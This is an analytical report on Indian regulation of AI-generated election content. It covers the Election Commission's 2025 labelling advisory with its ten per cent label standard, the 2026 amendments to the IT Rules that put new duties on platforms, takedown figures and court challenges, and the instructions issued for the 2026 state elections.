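The advisory's label wordings and three-hour deadline repeated earlier instructions, but most of its other requirements were new. ThePrint's *Take down AI content spreading misinformation within 3 hours of report* (2025), a news agency story, nevertheless described the advisory as "largely reiterating" earlier instructions. The Commission also kept an older duty to report unlawful content and fake accounts to platforms, and to take unresolved cases to the Grievance Appellate Committee, according to an ANI report in LatestLY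 (2025).

The advisory took effect at once and applies to all general elections and by-elections "until further orders", according to Business Today. The Commission therefore did not have to reissue it for each election. It is less clear whether the advisory applies between elections. The BJP's Assam video was plainly campaign material, but it appeared about six months before the Commission announced the election. A party could argue that the advisory applies only during an election period. The Commission could answer that the labelling clause covers material used "for campaigning purposes" and mentions no dates.

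### Who and what it covers

The Commission sent its advisory to the parties it recognises. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) lists candidates and campaign representatives among those who must comply. India has many registered parties that the Commission does not recognise, because they have not won enough votes or seats. Their candidates seem to fall under the advisory, but the parties may not.

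Supporters are a bigger omission. A volunteer who runs a popular fan page is not obviously a "campaign representative", and the removal clause mentions only official party handles. Suppose a party's social media team makes an unlabelled deepfake and sends it to twenty friendly influencers. The party has broken the labelling clause, since it used the video for campaigning, but an official can prove this only by tracing the video back to the party. If the influencers made the video themselves, the advisory probably doesn't apply to them.

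The Commission did not define "AI-altered". In January it asked for labels only on material that AI had "significantly" altered, but in October it dropped that word. Read literally, the new clause covers a candidate's portrait after a phone has automatically smoothed the skin, or a genuine speech after software has removed the wind noise. Each would need a label covering a tenth of the picture or lasting a tenth of the recording. Few parties would comply, and voters would learn nothing useful from the labels. The Commission may have meant only changes that affect what a viewer believes, but the clause contains no such limit.

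Parties may use any of the three labels, and the Commission did not match them to kinds of content. A party could label a scene that never happened "Digitally Enhanced", which suggests a genuine recording with better colour or sound, and still have used an approved label. The phrase "such as" before the three wordings presumably also allows a translation, which would make sense in Bihar, where most campaigning is in Hindi.

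Text no longer seems to need a label. January's "other materials" might have included AI-written speeches, captions or chatbot messages, but the October labelling clause lists only images, audio and video. The clause also excludes footage edited without AI, unless "synthetically generated" is broad enough to include it. A video like the 2024 one of Amit Shah, which its maker cut with simple tools, might therefore not need a label. But the October removal clause covers "manipulated content", so a party would still have to take such a video down.

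The October advisory does not exempt satire. An obvious caricature needs the same label as a realistic fake, and the notice may spoil the joke. Some makers whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed in 2024 were already making their images cartoonish so that viewers would recognise them as AI-generated, but the advisory still requires a label on such images.

### The ten per cent standard

For images and video, the label must cover "at least 10 per cent of the visible display area" (quoted in LatestLY, 2025). A vertical phone video is usually 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, so a label across its full width must be at least 192 pixels high. On a phone that displays the video 14 centimetres tall, the label would be at least 1.4 centimetres high, which is hard to overlook.

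| Material | Size or length | Smallest label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical video | 1,080 × 1,920 pixels | Full-width band 192 pixels high |
| Horizontal video | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels | Full-width band 108 pixels high |
| Square image | 1,080 × 1,080 pixels | Full-width band 108 pixels high |
| Short audio clip | 30 seconds | First 3 seconds |
| Recorded speech | 10 minutes | First minute |
| Very short audio clip | 5 seconds | First half-second |

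The band need not run the full width. A box 540 pixels wide and 384 high has the same area, and a party might prefer it if a band would cover the candidate's head. For video, the label must go on what the Commission called the "top hand of the screen". The phrase is garbled, but everyone who reported on the advisory took it to mean the top. The Commission did not specify a position for still images.

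Anyone can check this standard by measuring a screenshot, which is its main advantage over January's term, "prominent". A party whose label is 60 pixels high on a vertical video has clearly fallen short, and an official does not need to decide whether the video misled anybody.

The measurement is still inexact because the Commission did not say whether the label means the lettering or the whole coloured band behind it. If the band counts, a designer can reach 10% with small grey letters on a slightly darker grey strip, which few people will read. The advisory also requires a label to be "clear, prominent, and legible", so the Commission could object, but it would then be relying on judgment again.

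The clause also sets no minimum time for a video label, so a party could show the band for the first second of a 30-second video and claim to have met the standard. The natural reading is that the label should stay up throughout, since a viewer who joins halfway through is still watching synthetic content. But if only four seconds of the video come from AI, a party might just as sensibly label only those seconds, because a permanent label would make the genuine footage look fake.

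Audio has the opposite problem, because the Commission fixed a time but left the form of the notice vague. Read literally, the rule requires the label to cover the "initial 10% duration" of the clip, so a 30-second clip would open with three seconds of notice. Storyboard18 took the rule to mean that the party must announce the label during that period, and Media India Group read it similarly. On their reading, one second of speech within the first three would be enough. The difference grows with length, so a ten-minute speech would need a minute of warnings on the literal reading but only a single sentence on theirs.

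The rule hardly works for very short clips on either reading. The recording attributed to Nana Patole in November 2024 lasted five seconds, and a tenth of that is half a second, too short to say "AI-generated" intelligibly. A party can make the notice longer than the minimum, but a proportional rule protects least against the shortest clips, which are the easiest to fake and the hardest for detectors to judge.

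Many of the fakes that the Deepfakes Analysis Unit received in 2024 combined real video with a synthetic soundtrack. The October advisory treats these as video, so they need a visible label but apparently no spoken one, and someone who listens without watching would get no warning. Anyone can also remove a label after the party has complied, by cropping off the top tenth of a picture or trimming the first seconds of a recording.

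### Names, likenesses, removal and records

Each synthetic item must "prominently disclose" the name of the entity responsible for generating it, in the metadata or the accompanying caption. Metadata is information stored inside a file, such as the date and the software used. Ordinary users never see it, and platforms often remove it when someone uploads or forwards the file. A party that uses only the metadata can therefore comply without telling any voter who made the video. The "entity responsible" could be the party that ordered the video, the studio that made it or the company whose AI model produced it. The party's name is the useful one for accountability, and the Commission could have asked for it directly.

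The likeness clause is narrower than most summaries suggest. It bans content that is "unlawful and misrepresents the identity, appearance, or voice of any person" without consent, in a way reasonably likely to mislead voters. Storyboard18 left out the word "unlawful", while Waghre treated unlawful content and unauthorised likenesses as two separate prohibitions. Read literally, the clause requires all of these conditions, so it would allow a misleading fake that broke no law. The Commission probably did not intend this, and a court might read the clause more broadly, but a party's lawyer would certainly start with the literal reading.

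Even on the generous reading, the clause would not have covered the two September videos. The Congress could not obtain Heeraben Modi's consent, but it had marked the clip as AI and framed it as a dream, so the clip was unlikely to deceive anybody. The Assam video relied mainly on invented people. Both would probably have satisfied the October advisory's provisions specific to synthetic content if they had carried a large enough label and named their maker. Any objection would have to rest on other rules, such as the Model Code's ban on communal appeals.

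The Commission improved the removal rule slightly. In 2024 it had left "notice" undefined. Under the October clause, the three hours begin when the content is "noticed or reported", so they can begin with a complaint that nobody at the party has opened yet. The Commission still did not say whether a report has to go to the party, so a complaint to the Commission, like Supriya Sule's about the Maharashtra clips, might not trigger the deadline.

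The removal clause is also worded too broadly. As Joy quotes it, the clause covers "any instance of synthetically generated or AI-altered image, audio, or video" on a party handle, along with misinformation and manipulated content. Parties would then have to delete even labelled content, which would make labelling pointless. LatestLY and Storyboard18 report that the duty applies to content that violates the advisory or misleads, which is the only sensible reading.

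Finally, parties must keep internal records of all their AI-generated campaign material, including creator details and timestamps, and show them to the Commission when it asks. These records could be valuable evidence in an election petition, where they might show who made a fake video and when. However, the Commission didn't specify a format or how long parties must keep the records, and each party controls its own records until someone asks for them.

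A more basic weakness is that both the records and the labels depend on the party admitting that it used AI. A party that insists a recording is a genuine leak, as the BJP did in Maharashtra, would not label it or enter it in its log. The October advisory therefore works best on parties that are willing to let voters know they use AI. It adds little against deliberate deception except a clearer deadline for removal, and somebody still has to show that the content is fake.

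### What the Commission can do to a party that ignores it

The Commission relied on Article 324 for the October advisory, and under *Gill* that is probably enough for the basic instruction to label. *Union of India v. Association for Democratic Reforms* (2002) is also a helpful precedent, because the Supreme Court told the Commission to use Article 324 to collect information about candidates' criminal records, assets and education. Requiring AI labels serves a similar purpose, since it lets voters know whether a video is artificial. Parliament later put much of the candidate disclosure into statute and made filing false information an offence, but it has not done the same for AI labels.

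Before the October advisory, an advocate named Narendra Kumar Goswami asked the Supreme Court to have the Model Code prohibit undisclosed AI content, with criminal penalties for violations. He also wanted the Commission to set up a deepfake monitoring cell that would approve AI-made political advertisements in advance and order platforms to remove fakes in real time. In *Narendra Kumar Goswami versus Union of India & Ors*, an order of 16 May 2025, two judges declined to take up the petition because the Delhi High Court was already considering the same issues. They sent him there and asked the High Court to hear his suggestions, without ruling on whether the Commission could have done what he wanted.

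The October advisory has no penalty of its own, but the Commission can respond to a breach in several ways. The mildest is a public reprimand, in which it writes to a party's president, demands an explanation and publishes the result. According to Waghre, it directed X to take down posts in April 2024 and reportedly wrote to the presidents of both the BJP and the Congress about breaches of the Model Code along gendered lines. It could respond to a missing label in the same way within a day or two. The embarrassment might matter to a party in a close race, though a party that has gained several million views may think they were worth a reprimand.

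The police cannot easily enforce a labelling rule, because an FIR needs an offence and leaving out a label is not one. Officers would have to find another offence in the video, such as forgery, defamation or promoting enmity. The FIR over the Congress's video relied on charges of this kind even though the video was labelled. Labelling a video therefore does not protect a party from criminal complaints, and the police have nothing to investigate when an unlabelled video harms nobody's reputation.

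The Commission's most severe option comes from the Election Symbols (Reservation and Allotment) Order 1968, which it issued itself. Paragraph 16A lets the Commission suspend or withdraw a party's recognition if the party refuses to observe the Model Code or follow the Commission's lawful directions, but the Commission must first give the party a chance to defend itself. A party that lost its recognition could also lose the exclusive use of its symbol, such as the BJP's lotus or the Congress's open hand, which appears beside its candidates' names on the voting machine. That would hurt the party badly, because many Indian voters look for the symbol before the name.

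This power gives the advisory more legal backing than its name suggests, but a party would have two good arguments against its use. The first is that an advisory gives advice, while paragraph 16A covers directions. That argument would probably have succeeded against the January letter, but it is weaker against the October text, in which the Commission invoked Article 324 and wrote that parties "shall" comply. The second is that suspending a national party's recognition because some of its videos had small labels would look absurdly disproportionate. The Commission would have to justify the suspension in court, so the threat is credible only against a party that defies repeated and specific orders.

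A party might also object on free speech grounds. The Constitution allows the state to restrict speech only by "law", and a party punished over an unlabelled cartoon could argue that an advisory is not law. The Commission would reply that a label informs voters without restricting speech. That is reasonable for a short label but harder to defend when the label takes up a tenth of the screen.

Policy Circle's *AI in elections* calls the Commission's measures well-intentioned but "woefully inadequate", because its powers date from an era of pamphlets and televised rallies and its guidelines are reactive. The age of the powers seems the lesser problem, since Article 324 was broad enough for the Commission to write a detailed labelling standard. The Commission has no penalty between a reprimand and the loss of a symbol, such as a fixed fine for each unlabelled post, and it cannot easily create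 one without legislation.

According to training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, a party's own social media posts do not count as political advertising, so nobody checks their AI labels in advance.

### The Bihar vote

Bihar's election was the first held under the ten per cent standard, which had little time to affect the campaign. The advisory came only thirteen days before the first day of voting, and the silence period covered the last two. Parties had already made much of their material, so any that wanted to comply would have had to label existing videos and start a log in the busiest fortnight of the campaign.

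There is little evidence on compliance in Bihar, and nobody appears to have measured it. Waghre reports that AI-driven personal outreach, including the digital revival of dead politicians, was visible in the campaign. He also found that official BJP accounts, most prominently the Assam and Delhi units, mostly ignored the labelling guidelines in posts from across 2025. That makes good compliance in Bihar seem unlikely, although many of those posts came before the October advisory.

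There is just as little evidence of enforcement. The Commission had promised a strict watch, but it does not seem to have published a count of the posts it acted on in Bihar for missing labels, or named any party it reprimanded for leaving them off. Officials may have privately asked parties to fix or remove posts, but without published figures, voters cannot tell whether they did.

The uncertainty was especially damaging in Bihar because the Commission's neutrality was already in dispute there. Opposition parties said its hurried revision of the state's electoral rolls favoured the BJP, and critics warned that it could disenfranchise millions of people. When an authority can choose whether to reprimand a party and has no fixed scale of penalties, that party's rivals will suspect favouritism. Published figures would have given the Commission some defence against this charge.

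## February 2026: new duties for social media platforms

The Commission's advisories apply to parties and candidates, but not to the platforms that carry their videos. On 10 February 2026, the central government's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended the IT Rules, the 2021 rules on platforms under the Information Technology Act, to cover synthetic content. The changes took effect on 20 February, just over three weeks before the Commission announced the five elections. Unlike the advisories, they have the force of law, and a platform that breaks them can lose its legal protection for what its users post.

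The gazette text, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), mentions elections only in passing. Companies that offer AI tools must warn users that misuse may be punishable under several laws, including the Representation of the People Act 1951. On 26 February, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two references to criminal statutes and changed nothing else.

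### What counts as synthetic

The amendment regulates "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video created or altered "artificially or algorithmically" with a computer. The content must also appear real and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. The definition excludes AI-written text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) notes.

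This definition is narrower than the Commission's October advisory because it covers only content that looks real. An AI-generated cartoon of a minister needs a label under the advisory but not under the IT Rules, because nobody would mistake it for footage. The definition is also wider than the advisory in that it does not mention AI, so it can cover ordinary editing. The recut 2024 video of Amit Shah would probably count, since it looked genuine and changed what he had promised.

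MeitY made three exceptions:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction and noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and teaching or research material, unless it produces a false document
- use of software solely to improve things like accessibility, quality or translation, without generating or altering any material part of the original

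A portrait that a phone has automatically smoothed therefore needs no label, whereas the advisory, read literally, requires one.

The rules are harder to apply to translation. MeitY's answers to frequently asked questions, reproduced in its *IT Act & Rules* (2026), list translations and subtitles as exempt but voice cloning as synthetic. A campaign that dubs a Hindi speech into Tamil in the leader's cloned voice is both translating and cloning a voice. The gazette wording suggests the dubbed speech needs a label, because software generated the whole soundtrack. The ministry's answers are not a legal document, so a court could disagree with them.

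### Bans, labels and declarations

Platforms and AI tools that let people make or share synthetic content must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to block any that is unlawful. Unlawful content includes child sexual abuse imagery, intimate images shared without consent, forged documents and content that helps people obtain explosives. It also includes content that misrepresents a person's identity, voice, actions or statements, or an event, in a way likely to deceive. A fabricated confession by a candidate would fit that description. In its answers, the ministry gives fabricated recordings of election violence as another example.

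All other synthetic content may stay up if it carries a label. But whether a video deceives anyone may depend on whether it is labelled. It is unclear under the rules whether labelling a fake confession exempts it from the ban, so a cautious platform would remove it.

A visual label must be prominent, "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable". An audio clip must open with an audible notice. Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent metadata or a similar mark, including a unique identifier, that shows which company's system made or altered the content. An investigator could then trace a video to an AI tool, but would still need the tool's records to identify the customer. The Commission's advisory calls instead for the name of whoever made the content.

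Companies must not let users remove the label or the metadata. MeitY's examples of forbidden features are a "remove watermark" option and an option to export a file without its metadata. Filming the screen with a second phone still produces a copy without the metadata.

Large platforms have further duties before a post appears. These apply to "significant social media intermediaries", which the government defines as those with at least five million registered users in India. They must:

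1. ask the user to declare whether the content is synthetic
2. use technical measures to check the answer
3. attach a label if either the declaration or the check shows that the content is synthetic

This is the amendment's main improvement on the advisory, which depends on a party admitting that it used AI. Under the new rules, X would have had to check the BJP's 2024 Maharashtra audio clips even if the party had declared them real. X might not have caught them all, since even fact-checkers' tools did not work well on one of them.

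MeitY's explanatory note to this rule limits platforms to "reasonable and proportionate" measures for checking declarations, but it also makes them responsible for ensuring that no synthetic content appears without a declaration or label, which no detector can guarantee. The rules deem a platform to have failed in its duty if it knowingly permitted or promoted unlawful synthetic content, or failed to act on it. According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026), platforms must now look for synthetic content and deal with it even when nobody has complained.

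Private messages are a likely gap. The declaration rule covers services that enable "displaying, uploading, or publishing" but does not mention transmitting, which other parts of the amendment do. WhatsApp could argue that a forwarded video needs no declaration. It could also check little of what users send, because its encryption lets only the sender and recipient read messages.

### Three hours, and sometimes two

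The amendment shortened several deadlines, which MeitY's answers set out side by side.

| What starts the clock | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual content, morphed images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| User's request to remove other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
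| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

These deadlines cover all content and not only AI posts, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) explains.

The three hours run from the platform's receipt of the order or notice. In MeitY's example, a platform that hears from an official at 11 a.m. must disable a deceptive video by 2 p.m. This starting point is much clearer than the one in the Commission's rule for party handles, under which nobody can be sure when a party has "noticed" a post. The government must authorise the official in writing, and a police officer must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General. LiveLaw's *Facebook Page Blocking* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court enforced the rank requirement, setting aside a notice from a district Superintendent of Police that had led Meta to block a news company's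 page.

The two-hour deadline may matter more to a candidate. Someone whose voice has been cloned to confess to bribery can complain to the platform about impersonation without going through an official. In 2024, Lawyer's Voice complained to the Delhi High Court about the old 24-hour limit. However, when a complaint comes directly from a candidate, the platform must decide for itself whether the recording is fake, and a candidate caught on a genuine recording has a strong incentive to claim it is fake.

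### What a platform loses

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects a platform from liability for what its users post if the platform meets certain conditions, including following the IT Rules. This protection is known as "safe harbour". In July 2026 the government told Parliament that a company that did not comply with the new rules would lose safe harbour, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI.

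A platform that loses safe harbour can be sued over its users' posts, though the loss is not itself a fine or a conviction. If a user posts a deepfake that defames a candidate and the platform ignores a valid notice, the candidate could sue the platform as well as the user, and a court would decide whether the platform was liable for defamation. Even the possibility of liability is serious for a company that hosts billions of posts.

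That explains why platforms obey notices that, according to Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026), are not technically binding. A platform may refuse and defend the post in court, but without its immunity. The amendment also states that removing content in compliance with the rules does not endanger safe harbour. A platform therefore risks very little by deleting a lawful parody but could lose its immunity by keeping an unlawful fake, so most companies will delete when they have only three hours to decide.

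How far the rules apply to the makers of AI tools is less certain. In the same statement to Parliament, the government said that whether a chatbot or other generative AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does. A service that is not an intermediary would have no safe harbour to lose and, as the rules are worded, no duty to label what it produces.

### How the ten per cent figure dropped out

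LexisNexis reports that MeitY's October 2025 draft would have required companies to use a label covering at least 10% of the visual display or the first 10% of an audio clip. The Commission adopted the same figures for parties two days later. MeitY then dropped them from its final rules, but the Commission kept them.

| | MeitY's draft, October 2025 | MeitY's final rules, February 2026 | Commission's advisory, October 2025 |
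|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Platforms and AI tools | Platforms and AI tools | Parties, candidates and their representatives |
| Label on images and video | At least 10% of the display | "Prominent", with no size | At least 10% of the visible area |
| Label on audio | First 10% of the clip | Prominent notice at the start | First 10% of the clip |
| User's declaration and platform's check | Yes | Yes | No |
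| Legal force | None | Binding | Rests on the Commission's general powers |

The declaration and the duty to check it were already in the draft, as Mondaq's *2025 IT Rules Amendment* describes.

India's measurable standard for the size of AI labels appears only in an advisory with no penalty of its own, while the rule that carries a legal consequence leaves the size to judgment. If a party posts a vertical video with a label covering 4% of the screen, Instagram could reasonably consider the label prominent and take no action. The Commission could measure the same label and find a breach, but it could not use the IT Rules to make Instagram act.

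There were decent reasons for dropping the figure. In its comments on the draft, WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, opposed a fixed overlay and suggested California's "layered approach" as a model. This approach combines a visible notice with information embedded in the file. A band across a tenth of the picture shows viewers only that somebody used a computer, and cropping removes it. Embedded information can survive cropping and can record how the content was made. A fixed band would also disfigure a lot of harmless work, from films to advertisements, which the IT Rules cover all year round.

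Those arguments are much weaker for an election. A campaign lasts a few weeks, officials have to make decisions within hours, and rival parties will accuse them of bias whenever they rely on judgment. A measurable rule helps officials decide quickly and defend their decisions. MeitY could have kept a minimum label size for political material alone, but its rules treat a campaign video and a shampoo advertisement the same way.

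On 21 April 2026, two days before Tamil Nadu and the first part of West Bengal voted, MeitY proposed that a visual label stay on screen throughout the content. Deccan Chronicle's *Govt proposes stricter AI norms* (2026) printed the new wording. ThePrint pointed out that a notice shown only in a video's opening seconds would no longer be enough. The proposal still set no minimum size for the label, and comments stayed open until 7 May, after the votes were counted.

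It joined a package that MeitY had published on 30 March. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026) proposed making platforms follow the ministry's written advisories and guidelines as a condition of safe harbour. This would not make the Commission's advisory binding on platforms, though MeitY could issue a similar one itself. The rule was still a proposal on 22 August, when an official said the ministry might bring it into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

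### The objections and the government's replies

Critics of the draft worried that its definition would cover ordinary editing, and WITNESS proposed different wording. The government responded with the list of exceptions. The day after publishing the rules, it repeated that good-faith educational and technical uses need no label (Gupta, 2026, *Good-faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules*). The exceptions address most of the complaint, although it is still unclear whether dubbed speeches need a label.

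The three-hour limit is harder to defend. In *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, Singh (2026) sets out the main objection, which is that platforms have little time for human review and so will rely on automated systems that can't easily tell a deepfake from satire. Officials reply that the previous 36-hour limit was too long once a post had gone viral. Their argument is reasonable, particularly in elections, where 36 hours can take up most of the silence period. But faster removal helps only if the official who sends the notice has judged the post correctly, because the platform has little time to check.

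The public had no chance to comment on the three-hour deadline, because the October draft concerned labelling and the deadline appeared only in the final version. Fox Mandal's *AI Content* (2026) noted that the rules had changed substantially since the draft, with a new emphasis on speed. MeitY explained the new deadlines in its answers but did not address the lack of consultation.

Congress spokesperson Supriya Shrinate said that platforms had removed nine of the party's AI-generated satirical posts by 14 February, although the party had labelled them, Newslaundry reported. The new rules took effect on 20 February, so they cannot have caused those removals. The episode suggests that labelling gave satire little protection even under the old deadlines.

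### How many removal requests, and from whom

The government gave its fullest reply on 20 August. News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026) reported that the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, had said an article about automated blocking by Meta was misleading. The bureau also released national figures. According to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026), authorities sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses for removal between March and July, and 244,000 of them (82%) came from state governments.

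Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party* (2026) adds that the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a central body, sent 51,000 requests concerning scams. The bureau said that most of the centre's requests over the previous two years had involved fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. The bureau's statement is reassuring about the centre, but it does not cover the much larger number of requests from the states.

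The Indian Express obtained a count of orders rather than addresses. Dureja (2026), in *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, reports nearly 195,000 orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube in the same five months, or about 1,275 a day. Between October 2024 and October 2025, officials had sent only 2,312 through Sahyog, the Home Ministry's online portal for removal notices. Dureja attributes the new orders to the central government, which is hard to reconcile with the 82% from the states. The Wire's *Between March and July, Govt Issued a Blocking Order Every 68 Seconds* reports that most of the orders went through Sahyog, which states also use, and this probably explains the discrepancy. Neither count separates synthetic content or election posts from the rest.

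By its own count, Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026). Meta attributes the increase to another part of the February amendment, which requires large platforms to use automated tools to find exact copies of content they have already removed on official orders. Previously, they only had to "endeavour" to do so. The tools are now mandatory, so one notice can lead to thousands of removals.

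### The court challenges

Two cases in the Delhi High Court target that duty, which is in rule 4(4). The legal news site LiveLaw sued after Instagram restricted two of its reels about Supreme Court proceedings, and the court issued notice on 19 November (LiveLaw, 2026). On 25 November an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the Congress party's youth wing, challenged the rule's constitutional validity (Thapliyal, 2026, *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking*).

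The Youth Congress says that Meta blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes whose only common feature was Rahul Gandhi's name or photograph. Meta says that its system looks for identical copies and that the company is still refining it. Both accounts could be partly true if the system matches a photograph that appears in many different posts, but the court has not yet examined how the system works.

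In a case about the notices themselves, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani asked the Bombay High Court on 4 February, before the amendment, to halt Sahyog, according to Particle.news' *Kunal Kamra, Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay High Court to Halt Sahyog Portal* (2026). They argue that it bypasses section 69A of the Information Technology Act, a separate blocking power with safeguards such as reasoned orders and a hearing. Sinha notes that the Supreme Court relied on those safeguards when it upheld section 69A in 2015.

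None of the three challenges targets the labelling duty. A victory in Delhi would end compulsory automated matching but leave the three-hour limit in place. The Bombay case, if successful, could disrupt the system officials use to send most of their notices. Meta opposed the Youth Congress petition on 3 December (Jha, 2026, *Meta opposes Youth Congress petition in Delhi HC*), and the court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027.

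## March 2026: the rules for the five elections and Tamil Nadu's instructions

The amended IT Rules had been in force for nineteen days when the Commission called senior officials of the major social media companies to its headquarters in New Delhi on 11 March. On 15 March it announced the five elections and reminded parties to label synthetic content, without specifying the label's size. On 20 March Archana Patnaik, the Chief Electoral Officer of Tamil Nadu, repeated the ten per cent size standard to parties in her state.

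### The meeting with the platforms

The Commission wanted the companies to monitor content better, respond faster to election complaints and coordinate more closely with officials during the campaign. It also hoped to develop a framework for the responsible use of social media in elections within existing law, so it was not proposing new duties.

The platforms' new three-hour deadline for acting on official removal notices made such coordination more urgent. Akash Karmakar, a partner at the law firm Panag & Babu, told Reuters that removing content so quickly was "practically impossible", according to The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026). If he is even roughly right, it made sense to agree on working arrangements before the campaign, because an officer who doesn't know whom to contact at a platform can lose much of the three hours.

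In its April press note, the Commission described the platforms' deadline more strictly than the IT Rules do, writing that it had directed action on misleading or unlawful AI content within three hours of someone bringing it to a platform's notice. The IT Rules reserve the three-hour deadline for official orders and notices. If a candidate complained to YouTube about a doctored video, under the Commission's wording YouTube would have three hours to act, but under the Rules it would usually have 36. Only the deadlines in the IT Rules affect safe harbour, so a company short of staff would deal with official notices first.

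MeitY held a separate session with technology companies the same week. ThePrint's *‘Thinking-aloud exercise’* describes an informal, closed-door conversation with representatives of Meta, Google, OpenAI, Snapchat and ShareChat about deepfakes, bots and AI-generated misinformation. It lasted just under an hour. Officials wanted to know what platforms were already doing, and they gave no sign that new regulation was imminent. MeitY published its next draft rules on 30 March, less than three weeks later.

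### The labelling paragraph of 15 March

The Quint quotes the Commission repeating its requirement that parties, leaders, candidates and star campaigners "shall take necessary measures for prominent labelling" of any AI-generated or synthetic content they share on social media for campaigning. The Commission also gave the three familiar label wordings and asked for disclaimers on advertisements and promotional material that use synthetic content. In the same press note, it advised parties not to use AI tools to make deepfakes that spread misinformation or distort information.

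The Quint describes its source only as a press note on the website of Puducherry's Chief Electoral Officer. The officer's web page for the election, *General Elections to Puducherry Legislative Assembly, 2026* (2026), links to two notes dated 15 March, one from the Commission and one from the officer. The officer's note does not mention AI, so the wording is almost certainly the Commission's.

The paragraph closely follows the January 2025 advisory, which The Free Press Journal's *'Maintain Transparency And Accountability'* (2025) quoted at the time. The main change is the word "shall"; in January 2025 the Commission had only advised parties to label. The reminder that the Commission sent to Bihar's parties on 9 October 2025 is an even closer match. According to The Tribune's *No AI tricks this election*, it combined the same label wordings with a warning against deepfakes that distort information.

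The Commission sent that reminder fifteen days before it adopted the ten per cent standard. The most likely reason the figure was missing in March is therefore that somebody reused the Bihar text without updating it.

The size standard still applied. The October advisory covers every election "until further orders", and the March reminder omitted the size but did not withdraw the standard. However, a campaign worker who read only the March paragraph would have learned to label a video prominently, but not to measure the label, name the maker or keep records. A party with a tiny label could also say that it had followed the Commission's latest instruction, which is a weak defence but might be enough to avoid a reprimand.

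The Commission is quite capable of precision about disclosure. On the same day it announced eight by-elections in six other states, in the Election Commission of India's *Schedule for Bye-election to 8 (Eight) Assembly Constituencies* (2026). Candidates with criminal records must publicise them three times in newspapers and on television:

- within four days of the deadline for withdrawing from the contest
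- between the fifth and eighth days
- between the ninth day and the end of the campaign

A party that selects such a candidate must publish its reasons within 48 hours, including on its official social media accounts. The Commission cites two Supreme Court cases as the basis for these requirements. The by-election note does not mention AI, although the October advisory also covers by-elections.

At the press briefing on 15 March, Gyanesh Kumar promised takedowns and police cases over deepfakes in reply to a reporter from the news agency IANS. His answer, as quoted in Telangana Today's *EC warns against AI deepfakes while announcing Assembly poll dates* (2026), did not mention labels. Those measures suit a malicious fake but have little to do with a much more ordinary breach of the advisory, such as a party putting an unlabelled AI crowd in a video about its welfare schemes.

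### Puducherry's appeal to voters

In a note issued on 15 March, Puducherry's Chief Electoral Officer announced "Meiporul 2.0", an expanded version of a project from the 2024 general election. ("Meiporul" roughly means "truth" in Tamil.) The project relies on voters to pause and check any forwarded message about the election against the websites and social media accounts of the Commission and Puducherry's Elections Department before they believe it or pass it on.

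Unlike labels, this approach can help with a WhatsApp message that has lost its label or never had one. The staff who run the official accounts can tell voters that a message gives the wrong polling date, but they are much less likely to know whether a recording of a candidate is genuine, at least in the first few hours.

Parties would have had trouble finding the labelling standard on the Puducherry web page. Its list of official communications has no separate copy of the October advisory, though it includes Model Code instructions from 2024, which are older than the first request for labels.

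### Tamil Nadu's instructions

Patnaik issued her statement in Chennai on 20 March, 34 days before Tamil Nadu voted, whereas Bihar's parties had only thirteen days to prepare for the ten per cent standard. Tamil Nadu's parties had also had nearly five months since the October advisory, so they could not plausibly complain of short notice.

ThePrint's *Misleading, unlawful AI-generated political ads will be taken down* (2026), a news agency report, gives the fullest account. Patnaik told parties and candidates to put a clear and prominent label on "all AI-generated or digitally altered content". The label had to cover at least 10% of the display area, or the first 10% of an audio clip. They also had to clearly disclose the creator or responsible entity. She prohibited content that misrepresents someone's identity, voice or appearance without consent and is likely to mislead voters. Misleading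 or unlawful content on party handles had to come down "within three hours of detection or reporting".

| | Commission, October 2025 | Commission's labelling paragraph, 15 March 2026 | Tamil Nadu, 20 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Recognised parties, candidates, campaign representatives | Parties, leaders, candidates, star campaigners | Parties and candidates |
| What needs a label | Synthetic or AI-altered images, audio and video used for campaigning | AI-generated or synthetic content shared for campaigning | All AI-generated or digitally altered content |
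| How large | At least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of audio | "Prominent", with no size | At least 10% of the display area, or the first 10% of audio |
| Maker's name | In the metadata or caption | Not mentioned | Clearly disclosed |
| How fast to remove | Within three hours of notice or report | Not mentioned | Within three hours of detection or report |

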